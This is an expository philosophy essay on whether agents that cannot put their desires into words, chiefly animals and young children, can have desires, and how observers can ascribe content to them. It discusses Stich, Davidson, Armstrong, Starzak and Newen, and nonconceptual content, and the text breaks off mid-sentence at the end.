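# Desires that agents cannot put into words, and how to ascribe goals to those who have them

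## What it is to want something, to have a concept and to put a want into words

A desire is a state that moves an agent toward making something the case. People explain one another's behaviour by citing desires, usually paired with beliefs. They might say, for example, that Nora went to the kitchen because she wanted tea and thought there was some left. They explain animals' behaviour in the same way, but this is more difficult because a dog, unlike Nora, cannot say what it wants and may lack the ideas that any statement of its desire would use. Some human desires raise a similar difficulty, since people can act for years on motives they could not name or would sincerely deny.

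Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a case that philosophers still argue about. Fido, a dog, watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. The natural explanation is that Fido believes a bone is there and wants to get it. But Fido doesn't know what bones do in a body, and nobody could explain to him how a real bone differs from a good plastic copy, so it is doubtful that he has the concept of a bone. If he lacks it, can he have a desire about a bone? If he does want something, how could anyone else say what it is? The second question remains even if the answer to the first is yes, because Fido might want something quite definite for which English has no accurate sentence.

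### What a desire is

The content of a mental state is what it represents, so the content of a desire is what the agent wants. The content of Nora's desire is that she has some tea. A desire also has satisfaction conditions, the circumstances that would satisfy it. Philosophers commonly treat the two as equivalent, so that if someone wants p, their desire is satisfied if p comes true, however that happens. Grant and Phillips-Brown reject this in *Getting what you want*, because spoiled milk usually won't satisfy a person who wants milk. With an animal, it is easier to start with satisfaction conditions, because an observer can see what makes a dog stop digging, although the dog may also stop because it is tired.

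Theories differ over what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view identifies desires with dispositions to act. In the simplest version of this view, an agent wants p if it is disposed to act in ways that bring p about. This definition is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Most defenders therefore say that an agent wants p if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring p about.

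Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version, which Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes in full, has two halves:

- An agent desires that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make p true, supposing its beliefs, whatever they are, were true.
- An agent believes that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to fulfil its desires, whatever they are, supposing p and its other beliefs were true.

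Each half uses the notion that the other half defines, so behaviour alone determines neither state. Fido's pawing fits a desire for the bone and a belief that the bone is down there, but it fits equally well a desire for cool earth and a belief that the earth is cool there. Stalnaker gets out of the circle by adding a causal condition on belief. A state is the belief that p only if, under optimal conditions, the agent would be in it only when p holds, and because p holds. Fido is in his present state because a bone went into the ground, so his belief is about the bone, and his digging then shows what he wants.

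This account does not require an agent to have language. Stalnaker holds that the form in which an agent represents a possibility is not essential to the content, so a dog and a person could want the same thing even if they represent it in entirely different ways. But the account also makes contents coarse. If a content only separates some possible situations from others, then wanting water in the bowl and wanting H2O in the bowl are the same desire, and a dog that wants water also wants H2O. Stanley counts this coarseness among the serious worries about the view, because the same reasoning implies that there is only one mathematical truth, which anyone who knows that 0 = 0 knows.

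The functional theory defines a desire by its place in a network of causes and effects. Stich describes the network that common sense assumes, using a dog as an example. Going without food makes the dog desire food. If it also believes that there is a meaty bone in the next room, it will tend to want to go there, unless it believes that it will get a severe shock there. On this theory, any creature whose inner states are related in these ways has desires, whether or not it can speak. Stich argues that dogs and people are so alike in ancestry and behaviour that it would be odd if this pattern explained people but not dogs.

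Ruth Millikan and David Papineau use "function" in a different, biological sense. They hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions. Their version handles a case that is a problem for the dispositional theory. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault may become disposed to serve that way because of that belief. She does not want the double fault, and causing it is not part of the belief's function. On this approach, an animal's evolutionary history is part of the evidence about what it wants.

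Another family of theories holds that to desire something is to see it as good. These theories have more trouble with speechless agents than the others do. Rats, as the *Desire* entry points out, seem to want to get away from cats, yet they seem to have no concept of goodness. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to want p is for p to appear good, which takes less than a judgement. A face can likewise look like Mikhail Gorbachev's before anyone forms a belief about whose it is. The entry doubts that things appear good to rats even in this sense. A defender could deny that rats want anything, credit them with some minimal perception of value, or allow that rat desire and human desire are different kinds of state. Denying rats all desires looks hardest to defend, because "it wants to get away from the cat" predicts so well what a rat will do.

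Other theories explain desire in terms of pleasure or learning. Timothy Schroeder, for instance, holds that an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning. The organism must then be able to represent p, but it does not need words. So most theories of desire allow for an agent that wants things and cannot say so. The harder dispute is over what such an agent can represent, which depends on what it takes to have a concept.

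### How much it takes to have a concept

The least demanding standard in common use for having a concept is the ability to tell instances of it from other things. An agent that reliably treats bones one way and sticks another way has, by this standard, some concept of a bone, and Fido meets it as long as the bones are typical. Many researchers require more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a requirement that the representation be abstract, meaning that it goes beyond what the animal can represent perceptually, and a further requirement that it be able to play a role in cognition.

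In 1982 the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a considerably stricter requirement, which he called the generality constraint. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) quotes and analyses it. Someone who can think that x is F must also be able to think that x is G, and so on for every property he has a conception of. He must also be able to think that other things, such as y and z, are F. On this view, thoughts are built from parts that the thinker can recombine.

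By that standard, if Fido can think that the bone is buried and that his master is at the door, he must also be able to think that the bone is at the door and that his master is buried. It is hard to believe that a dog could think the last of these. Evans did exempt combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime", but the thought that his master is buried does make sense.

Evans himself conceded that human thought only approximately meets the constraint, so a reading strict enough to rule out the dog without further argument would probably rule out many people too. Peter Carruthers has proposed a weaker reading, on which a thinker need manage only some of the recombinations. Elisabeth Camp instead stresses that the creature must be able to have the thought independently of any particular stimulus, so Fido would have to be able to think of the bone when nothing he sees or smells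 prompts him. *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals* adds intermediate grades between stimulus-bound thinking and fully free recombination. Clapp and Duhau observe that the readings of the constraint that are easiest to accept also imply the least.

The strictest standard for having a concept requires the ability to give reasons. On this standard, someone who has the concept of a bone can justify calling something a bone, see what follows from its being one and answer a challenge to the claim. Dogs and human infants do not meet this standard. Robert Brandom, the American philosopher best known for such a view, holds that having concepts requires the rational use of language.

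Quilty-Dunn argues that concepts are representations of a certain sort, and that having one does not, in principle, require any particular mental ability. If he is right, failing a test of recombination or reasoning shows only that an animal cannot do certain things with a concept it may well have.

### Whose concepts a description may use

These standards matter to desire because many philosophers accept a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls the conceptual constraint. Under this rule, whoever states the content of a person's thought or desire may use only concepts that the person has. The entry's example is a man who believes that his car is in the driveway. A physicist could correctly describe the same state of affairs as an arrangement of particles, but that description would misstate what the man believes.

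Two ideas together support the rule: that a statement of content should be as faithful as possible to how the thinker apprehends the world, and that how a thinker apprehends the world depends on the concepts he has. Relaxing the rule requires giving up one of them. Stalnaker, by using coarse contents, in effect drops the demand for faithfulness. Others defend nonconceptual content, which a state can have even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify it. They keep the demand for faithfulness but deny that thinkers can apprehend things only through concepts.

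The conceptual constraint has implications for dogs only when combined with a standard for having a concept. Under the lowest standard, Fido can want a bone, or at least something close to one. Under the reason-giving standard, nobody can put what Fido wants into words. Philosophers who apply different standards can therefore disagree about his desire even if they agree on every fact about his behaviour.

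The constraint also applies only to opaque ascriptions, which describe the object of a desire as the agent thinks of it. Transparent ascriptions may use any correct description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* illustrates the difference with Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman stories, who hopes that Superman will help her. If she has never heard of the planet Krypton, where Superman was born, then the report "Lois hopes that someone born on Krypton will help her" is false when read opaquely, because it attributes to her a concept she lacks. The same report is true when read transparently, because the person whose help she hopes for was born on Krypton.

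David Armstrong proposed in 1973 that ordinary talk about animals is transparent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains that, on his view, when we say that Fido believes the cat is up the tree, we identify a state of affairs without claiming anything about how Fido thinks of it. By the same reasoning, we can truly say that Fido wants the bone without assuming he has our concept of a bone.

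Such a transparent report is useful because it picks out the right object, but an observer can't tell from it what else would satisfy the desire. Suppose Fido's master bought the bone on Tuesday. Then "Fido wants the thing his master bought on Tuesday", read transparently, is just as true. Yet if somebody swapped the bone overnight for another just like it, Fido would presumably dig up the new one and be quite content. To learn what else would satisfy him, an observer needs something closer to an opaque description. Donald Davidson, the best-known sceptic about animal thought, doubted that anything short of speech could show which opaque description is correct.

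### Ways of failing to say what one wants

To articulate a desire is to state correctly, in words or some other shared code, what one wants. Agents fail at this for different reasons. Fido fails because he has no language, but he may still have the relevant concept, unless concepts depend on language. A small child may speak well enough but lack the concept she needs to state her desire accurately. She objects whenever her brother gets the bigger slice and is content when the slices match, but she has no notion of fairness and could not yet be taught to use one. So either her desire is about something simpler than fairness, such as slices that look the same, or the conceptual constraint is false.

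An adult who has resented a colleague for years is in a different position. She knows what envy is and recognizes it in others, but when asked why she keeps voting against the colleague's projects, she sincerely cites budgets. She has the relevant concepts, so the conceptual constraint gives no reason to doubt that she wants the colleague to fail. But she lacks access to her own state, so the dispute is about how well people know their own minds.

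Because the obstacles differ, the answers may differ too. One could consistently accept that the envious colleague has a hidden desire, deny that the child desires fairness and suspend judgement on Fido. The evidence also differs. Fido's behaviour is the only evidence of what he wants. The child can answer questions, but in terms that may be too coarse to settle the matter. The colleague gives a clear answer that conflicts with what she does, so an observer has to decide which to believe. An agent can also face more than one obstacle at once, as Fido does if he lacks both the words and the concept.

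The problem is most acute for desires that can be described accurately only with concepts that take a lot to possess, such as self, future or biological fitness. We can call these demanding desires. How demanding a desire is doesn't depend on its strength. Severe thirst is undemanding on most views, while a mild preference for being remembered after one's death is very demanding. A gazelle running from a lion may want only to get away from the lion, or it may want to stay alive, which seems to require some idea of itself and of the future. During the chase it would run in the same direction either way.

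## The argument that a creature without the concept cannot have the desire

If an agent can want only what it can conceive of, then Fido cannot want a bone unless he has the concept of one, and a gazelle with no idea of the future cannot want to have a future. Philosophers usually make this argument about belief and leave desire to follow. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

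1. We are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in ascribing specific beliefs to them.
2. We are not justified in ascribing specific beliefs to animals.
3. So we are not justified in ascribing beliefs to animals.

The first premise seems uncontroversial. Saying that a dog believes something doesn't explain why it is barking up a tree. We explain the barking only when we say that the dog believes a squirrel is up there and wants to catch it. Saying only that the dog wants something doesn't explain the barking either, so if the premise holds for belief, it holds for desire too.

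Donald Davidson defended the second premise by arguing that animals have no specific beliefs for us to ascribe, while Stich defended it by arguing that we cannot state what an animal believes. If Davidson is right, Fido wants nothing, whereas Stich's argument allows that Fido may want all sorts of things that no English sentence can report.

### Davidson's web of beliefs

Davidson began by asking exactly which belief an animal is supposed to have. *The Beliefs of Mute Animals* (Gozzano 2007) retells the relevant example, which comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up at the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is in the tree, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could just as well say it thinks a small furry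 object is in the tallest object in the yard. Davidson thought that only speech could settle which description is right.

Wright (1978) thought this supported a stronger conclusion than Davidson drew. Suppose Fido's master is also the president of the bank. If nothing can justify saying that Fido believes his master is at home, rather than that he believes the president of the bank is at home, then it is doubtful whether Fido's behaviour gives any sense to the description we choose. The same goes for desires. When Fido whines at the door in the evening, we say that he wants his master, but we would need some reason to say this rather than that he wants the president of the bank.

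An observer could find out whether Fido wants his master as president of the bank. If the bank appoints a new president and Fido still whines for the old one, his desire does not depend on who holds the office. Several philosophers, among them Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez, have argued that experiments on what animals discriminate could narrow down the candidate descriptions in this way. "His master" and "whoever smells and sounds like that" are harder to separate. Fido might give the same welcome to an impostor with the right smell and voice, but we would not know whether he had been fooled or had got what he wanted.

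Davidson aimed a second argument at every ascription of belief to animals, including transparent ones. It goes like this:

1. What a belief is about depends on its place in a web of other beliefs.
2. The web must contain a vast number of beliefs, most of them true.
3. Animals have no such web.
4. So no state of an animal is a belief about cats, trees or bones, or about anything else.

The first premise is that someone who believes that a squirrel is in the tree must also have beliefs about what squirrels and trees are, which depend on further beliefs. To show why most of these beliefs must be true, Davidson asked whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. In a passage Stich quotes, he pointed out that we identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a very large, hot star, and asked whether we can be sure that someone who believes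 none of this is thinking about the earth. "Too much mistake simply blurs the focus," Davidson concluded, and he thought that too few beliefs would blur it as well.

This argument also applies to desire. Desires have content in the same way beliefs do, so if a dog can't have beliefs about squirrels, it can't want to catch one either. Davidson placed a further condition on desire. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he held that understanding another creature presupposes shared values as well as shared beliefs. Dogs arguably share more of our values than our beliefs, since they like food, warmth and company and dislike pain, much as we do.

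The usual objection is that if every difference in background beliefs mattered, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing, since no two people share all their background beliefs. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore take this to refute the radical form of the view. Davidson could answer that he never gave a fixed list of beliefs a thinker must have and asked only for a great many. But then the requirement is a matter of degree, and it is not obvious why a small set of connected beliefs could not support a few simple thoughts.

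In 2000 the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock defended roughly this position. He accepted that Davidson's points about concepts and webs of belief limit what animals can think, but denied that they rule out simple thoughts that behaviour can express without language. He also conceded that our words fit such thoughts awkwardly, because we connect the words with things that the animal does not. When we say that Fido wants a bone, for example, we connect the word "bone" with skeletons and anatomy, but Fido makes no such connection.

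Gozzano explains how a thought could be coarser than ours and still be a thought. The float gauge in a water tank indicates water, and so equally indicates H2O, and it can be wrong only if some part of it has broken. Malcolm's dog is wrong about the cat even though its eyes and brain work properly, so it needs more information rather than repair. For Gozzano, a state that can be wrong in this way has the sort of content belief requires, even if that content lumps together descriptions a person would keep apart. How finely an animal divides things up depends on whether its behavior changes when the same thing appears to it differently. We can study an animal's desires in the same way, by changing how an outcome appears and seeing whether the animal still pursues it.

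### Whether wanting requires the concept of belief

Davidson put most weight on another argument, from his 1982 paper "Rational Animals". As Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, summarizes the paper, a creature has propositional attitudes if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. (Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case.) Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

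1. If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. So if it has propositional attitudes, it has language.

Only the first step concerns desire. It is plausible given Davidson's account of action, in which the reason for an action pairs a desire with a belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. Nora's desire for tea will not lead her to the kitchen unless she has some belief about where the tea is. A critic could reply that very simple animals have goals without beliefs, but people who want to credit dogs with desires are usually willing to credit them with beliefs too. The other two steps are more controversial.

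Davidson's second step relied on surprise. Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, reaches in and finds none. Davidson thought that her surprise involves realizing that her earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. Peter Carruthers gives a simpler account, in which a mechanism in her brain registers a conflict between "there is a coin" and "there is no coin", then widens her eyes and makes her more alert. This mechanism does not represent the fact that she had a belief.

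The appeal to surprise relies on a more general idea, that a creature has thoughts only if it can recognize its own mistakes. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* apply this idea to goals, using the example of male wasps that try to mate with the hammer orchid because its lip resembles a female wasp. Whether the wasp is mistaken depends on its goal, which might be just to mate or to have young. People can separate these goals, for example by using contraception. The wasp just copulates, so nothing seems to determine which goal it has.

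The example shows that a wasp's goal may be less definite than our descriptions of it, but not that a definite goal requires the concept of a mistake. If two possible goals called for different behavior, and an animal did what served one of them, we would have a reason to ascribe that goal rather than the other, whatever the animal thought about its own errors. A desire can also go unfulfilled without anyone being mistaken. If the gate is locked, Fido doesn't get his bone, though all his beliefs may be true. To be frustrated, he has to be sensitive to the difference between having the bone and not having it, which seems to require less than a concept of truth and falsity.

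The third step depends on what Davidson called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Murphy illustrates it with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as it would to a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a wrong response, and Davidson thought that only exchanges of this kind could give a creature the idea of getting something wrong. But as Roskies points out, the monkeys could learn the same thing without speech, through joint action. Davidson also claimed that creatures need language to ascribe beliefs to each other, on the grounds that such ascriptions are unjustified without speech. Robert Lurz replies that triangulating requires only that a creature ascribe beliefs, justified or not.

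Davidson admitted that he could not prove that communication was the only route to the idea of objective truth. Couto argues from such admissions that Davidson never denied that animals think, and claimed only that we could not confirm that they do. If Couto is right, Davidson was closer to Stich than most of his readers suppose.

Roskies tests the second and third steps against research on children. The results depend on what counts as having the concept of belief. On a demanding reading, a child has it when she can credit someone with a false belief. In the standard test, the child sees a character put something away and leave. Someone else then moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Children usually fail such tests until they are about four. But much younger children say things like "I want the green monkey!", and it is hard to deny that they want it.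 So it seems that a child can have desires and beliefs before she has the concept of belief, and that the second step is false.

Some psychologists think the standard test underestimates children, because it depends heavily on language and self-control. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor's behaviour didn't fit what she should have believed. If that reflects a grasp of false belief, children have the concept before they acquire most of language, and the third step is false. Attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results, and Roskies allows that the infants may be tracking something simpler than belief. But if they are, the four-year-olds still pose a problem for the second step. To avoid both problems, a defender of the argument would have to show that children acquire the concept at about the time they begin to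 talk.

On an undemanding reading, having the concept of belief means only grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies cites experiments, published by Karen Wynn in 1992, in which five-month-olds watched a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. They looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one toy than when it revealed two. Monkeys react similarly when something violates their expectations. If longer looking is surprise in Davidson's sense, creatures without language have the concept of belief. If it is only the kind of conflict detection that Carruthers describes, it is not evidence of whether they have that concept, but then surprise no longer supports Davidson's second step.

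On an intermediate reading, a creature must be able to explain others' behaviour by the beliefs they hold. Roskies found no compelling evidence that nonhuman animals can do this, and she leaves open whether doing so requires language. But Davidson lacks a reason to think that wanting a green monkey, or a bone, depends on such an ability.

### Stich's dilemma

Stich presents a case for animal beliefs and a case against them, each of which looks conclusive on its own. His argument does not depend on any claim about the concept of belief.

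The case for ascribing desires to animals rests on how we explain behaviour. Stich describes a man who watches his wife put beer in the refrigerator. Later, while eating salty chips, he remarks that he would like a beer, and he goes and gets one. Any plausible explanation of this must mention what he believes and what he wants. The same kind of explanation works for a dog, with different food and no remark, and it can have several stages. Fido may believe that scratching at the door will get his master to open it, and that he can reach a bone once it is open. His desire for the bone then gives rise to a desire to have the door open, which in turn gives rise to a desire to scratch.

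Stich admits that some future theory might explain dogs' behaviour without appealing to beliefs and desires. The theory might be behaviourist, though he thinks this barely possible, or it might describe information processing in terms that match nothing in common sense. But because dogs and people are so alike, he expects that such a theory could be adapted to people too. Denying that Fido has desires would therefore also cast doubt on whether people have them.

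Stich argues that we should not say that Fido, a dog, believes there is a bone in the yard, because Fido knows too little about bones. He recognizes typical bones, but he would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale, and he would be fooled by a realistic plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein. We would balk at ascribing the belief to a human being who was that ignorant about bones, so we should not ascribe it to Fido either. The same reasoning applies to the concepts of meat, yards and burying, until we have no words left for what he believes. Stich says explicitly that the argument also covers desires about bones.

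But the comparison with an ignorant human is less persuasive for desire. We say that a baby wants its bottle without assuming that the baby knows what bottles are. Perhaps we read such reports transparently, or set a lower standard for wanting than for believing. Either way, Stich would need to explain why the lower standard is a mistake.

He traces the difficulty to how we ascribe content in general:

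1. We can say what a creature believes about something only if it shares a large part of our own network of beliefs about that subject.
2. Dogs share too little of our network on almost any subject.
3. So we cannot say what dogs believe.

Davidson required a background of true beliefs, whereas Stich requires a background of beliefs like ours. On Stich's view, we could not say what a creature believed or wanted if it lacked most of our true beliefs, even if it had no false ones. His view allows that a dog may have a small web of its own beliefs and desires that we cannot translate. Starzak and Newen compare this with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him.

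### Armstrong's transparent reading and the panda

David Armstrong had tried to escape the dilemma by reading our reports about animals transparently. According to him, when we say that a dog believes his master is at the door, we mean that the dog has a belief of the form R(a, b). Here *a* is a concept of the dog's that picks out the man we call his master, *b* is one that picks out the door, and R is one that applies to the same pairs of things, or nearly the same, as our word "at". We don't yet know what these concepts are. Armstrong thought finding out might take "generations of work by animal psychologists", but he saw no obstacle in principle.

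Stich's first objection is that English has no form of words that behaves as Armstrong needs. We do have a reading of "Todd believes that the Postmaster General is Irish" on which we can replace "the Postmaster General" with any other name or description of the same man. But Armstrong also has to allow us to replace the predicate, the part that says what the man is like. The inference would run:

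- S believes that *Pa*.
- Everything that is *P* is *Q*, and everything that is *Q* is *P*.
- So S believes that *Qa*.

Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class. The people who are going to audit the class happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. By this rule, Jones believes that the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity, but nobody talks about belief this way.

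Stich calls this objection superficial, because Armstrong could introduce a new verb, "believes\*", that permits both kinds of replacement. We could then truly say that Fido believes\* that there is a bone in the yard, as long as he has some belief whose parts refer to the same things as ours, whatever terms it is in.

The problem goes deeper for desire. A hungry dog may want a bone without wanting any particular one, so a transparent report has no object to pick out, and only the predicate can specify what he wants. Desires are also typically about situations that don't yet exist, and two predicates that apply to the same things now may apply to different things later. Suppose all the bones in town come from one butcher, who sells nothing else. By Armstrong's rule, "Fido wants\* a bone" and "Fido wants\* something from that butcher" are both true. If the butcher starts selling cabbages,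 only the first indicates what would satisfy Fido. So even if the new verb captures what a dog's beliefs are about, it does not give the satisfaction conditions of his desires.

Stich's other objection is that even generations of research would not tell us what Fido believes when he sees a bone. Psychologists might discover exactly which objects Fido treats as bones. They might find that he tenses with anticipation at an object when and only when it has all of a long list of properties, P1 to Pn, covering shape, surface, hardness and the molecules that give the right flavour and smell. We still couldn't say that he believes there is a bone in front of him, for the reasons already given. It is even less plausible that he believes there is an object in front of him with properties P1 to Pn, because only somebody who knew a lot of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

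This objection relies on the conceptual constraint. Stich rejects the list because Fido lacks the concepts in it, although it might perfectly describe the range of things Fido goes for. Someone who drops the constraint, or who credits Fido with nonconceptual content, could accept the list as a statement of what he wants. Even then, the list includes plastic bones with the right coating, and Fido's delight at one of them doesn't show whether he got what he wanted or was fooled. If he gnaws it for a while, gives up and goes back to digging, it seems more likely that he wanted something the fake could not provide.

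### Why Stich thinks the question has no answer

Stich says he has shown that animals have states that work like beliefs but that we cannot put into words. He is uncomfortable both with calling these states beliefs and with denying that they are.

If we say yes, we have to accept beliefs that, as far as anyone can tell, are neither true nor false, because we normally say what would make a belief true by stating its content. We also lose much of our notion of rationality, since reasoning well largely means inferring truths from other truths.

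If we deny that dogs have beliefs because we cannot state what they believe, we must deny beliefs to some people too. A future scientist might explain to her students a theory so unlike ours that we could not state it, and we would have to say that she was expressing no beliefs. Whether a state counted as a belief would depend on how closely its owner's other beliefs resembled ours, and Stich thinks a science of behaviour has no use for such a distinction.

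Our ordinary concept of belief combines a causal role with a content that we can express. The two nearly always go together in the people around us, so we have never had to decide which matters more when only one is present. Stich concludes that the question whether animals have beliefs is moot, and that more facts about animals would not settle it.

It may also be moot whether animals have desires. If nobody could state the content of Fido's desire, nobody could say what would satisfy it. That seems worse than a belief without a truth value, because a desire moves an agent toward something in particular. But we are a little less helpless with desires than with beliefs, because we can give Fido one object after another and see which ones end his search. This tells us something about what he wants, though it doesn't give us a sentence that captures how he thinks of it.

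### Evidence of belief and desire before their content is known

Starzak and Newen reject both premises of the argument they set out. They reject the first because they think we can, and must, establish that an animal has beliefs before we can say what it believes.

They contrast belief with the state of an ant that carries a dead nestmate out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers the carrying, and anyone who knows that the ant has registered the smell can predict more or less what it will do. A belief alone doesn't allow such a prediction. Harry's belief that the sun is shining may send him to the beach if he wants a tan, or keep him at home if he is worried about skin cancer. The sign of a belief is that the same information can lead to many different actions, depending on what else the creature believes and wants. An observer can't see this in a single action and has to look at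 a whole pattern of behaviour and how it changes.

Learning is not enough either. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the intruder away. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless, but this changes only what sets off the display. Once a plover has classed something near its nest as a predator, it always responds in the same way. Ruth Millikan would call the bird's state a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, which both registers a fact and directs an action. Vervet monkeys are a mixed case. Their representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are closely tied to particular ways of fleeing, but the monkeys use what they know about social relations for many purposes. Starzak and Newen conclude that states can be more or less belief-like, with no sharp line.

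The test for desire is the reverse of the test for belief. The evidence that an animal has a desire, and not just a routine, is that it pursues the same outcome by different means as its information changes. But the two tests are connected, because information that is not tied to any action must combine with a motivational state before the animal does anything. So good evidence that an animal has beliefs in this sense is also good evidence that it wants something, even if we can't yet say what.

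A critic might object that we can't recognize that an animal is using information flexibly without already saying what the information is about. Starzak and Newen partly concede this. They treat such early ascriptions as a way to find animals worth closer study, much as Daniel Dennett ascribes attitudes wherever doing so predicts behaviour. But they also want an account of what the animal really represents.

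### How far an approximate description can go

Against the second premise, Starzak and Newen argue that a description of content need not be exact to explain behaviour. No two people have the same web of beliefs, so if content depends on the whole web, every description of another person's belief is approximate. Yet we still explain the behaviour of people who lived two thousand years ago. Stich never demanded a perfect match, but they think he wrongly assumed that we know how much similarity is enough. They hold that how much is enough varies with our purposes, and that we can usually agree on it in a given case.

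Starzak and Newen take an example from Eric Schwitzgebel in which a boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school. His mother says that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict, which explains the tears even if Davy never caught his teacher's name. The example is a weak answer to Stich, because it only replaces one way of referring to the teacher with another. Stich did not object to that; his difficulty was with predicates such as "is a bone". Another of their examples comes closer to answering him. A three-year-old who believes that uncle Bob is coming tomorrow starts painting a picture for him. She could not define "uncle", but we allow for this without thinking, because we know roughly what three-year-olds can do. Starzak and Newen think we can make similar allowances for animals, since we share with many of them basic ways of representing objects, space, number and agency.

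Starzak and Newen apply this to rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats can learn that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They can also rearrange what they have learned when the task changes, for instance by ignoring some of the arms. Starzak and Newen therefore ascribe to such a rat the belief that, given ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, "I will find chocolate in arm7 at midday".

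The description predicts where the rat will go and makes it reasonable to say that the rat wants the chocolate. But it also contains the words "I" and "midday", and the rat could do everything in the experiment without a concept of itself or of the time of day. This doesn't affect predictions about which arm the rat will choose, but it matters a great deal for demanding desires, because the dispute there is about whether the animal has concepts such as self and future. For example, "The gazelle wants to stay alive" may predict that the gazelle will flee without showing that it has any idea of its own future.

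## Nonconceptual content, and whether desires can have it

If the conceptual constraint applies to every mental state, a rat that lacks the concepts of itself and of midday cannot have exactly the belief that Starzak and Newen ascribe to it. Defenders of nonconceptual content think some states are exempt. They have argued for this mainly about perception, and it is not obvious that their arguments carry over to desire.

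Gareth Evans introduced the idea of nonconceptual content in 1982. He applied it to information from the senses, which he took to be unconscious until the thinker applies concepts to it. Most later writers apply the idea to conscious experience instead. Crane's *The nonconceptual content of experience* defines it broadly enough to cover both. Crane's simplest example is a tree with 70 rings, which carries the information that it is 70 years old. The tree has no concept of a year, whereas a woman who believes that she is 70 must have one. Trees have no minds, so the example shows only that carrying information doesn't require concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content need a mental state that also carries information without requiring concepts.

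### Shades of red, rules of grammar and hidden objects

Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Laurence and Margolis (2012) note in *The Scope of the Conceptual* that people can distinguish millions of shades, but English has only about eleven basic colour terms, and compounds like "lime green" add comparatively few. Someone looking at two slightly different red paint chips sees the difference but may have no concept more specific than red for either shade. Her experience therefore seems to represent colour more finely than her concepts do.

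John McDowell, the best-known opponent of nonconceptual content, replied in 1994 that she does have a concept for each shade. While she looks at the chip, she can think "that shade", and this thought is as fine-grained as her experience. McDowell took such a concept to involve an ability to recognize the shade, and this ability must last at least briefly after the experience ends.

Sean Kelly objected with an imagined case in which a man always sees that two colour chips differ in shade when they are side by side. An examiner then shows him one of them alone, ten times, and asks whether it is the chip that was on the left. He says yes five times and no five times. Kelly concluded that the man perceives the shade but has no concept of it, because having a concept requires being able to identify its instances again. Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, thinks the case instead refutes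 Kelly's requirement, because the man understands the question whether that colour is the one he saw before, and he could hardly understand it without being able to think about the colour.

Peacocke (2001) points out in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* that nobody can recognize a shade on seeing it for the first time, yet that first experience is already of a specific shade. This seems a good objection to McDowell's version, though it doesn't apply to the view that looking at a colour is enough to have a concept of it. But on that view, the experience explains why the viewer has the concept, so it is hard to see how the concept could explain what the experience represents.

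A different argument starts from processes that nobody is aware of. Speakers of a language follow rules of syntax that linguists state in technical terms most speakers have never learned. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing registers "zero-crossings", which mark sharp changes in the image's brightness, though few people who can see have the concept of a zero-crossing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these states from unconscious beliefs. A person can believe that the earth goes round the sun without thinking about it, but she still needs the concept of the sun. Her knowledge of grammar, however, is cut off from her other beliefs, so she can't combine a rule of syntax with them to draw new conclusions. McDowell responds that such processes only behave as if they had content. Even if he is wrong, these states belong to mechanisms inside a person,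 and we want to know about the desires of the person herself.

Peacocke now regards infants and animals as the most important evidence for nonconceptual content. In a 1987 experiment, Renée Baillargeon got infants used to a screen that swung through 180 degrees. She then put an object behind the screen, and the infants' interest revived when the screen appeared to pass through the object. They seem to have expected the object to stop it. Many psychologists think that infants keep such knowledge in a specialized system that does not exchange information with other systems. If so, infants cannot freely recombine what they represent, as Evans's generality constraint requires, and their representations of objects are not conceptual by that standard. Animals also seem to share some of our perceptions. A cat can apparently see a surface as being at a certain distance and slant, even if it has no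 concepts.

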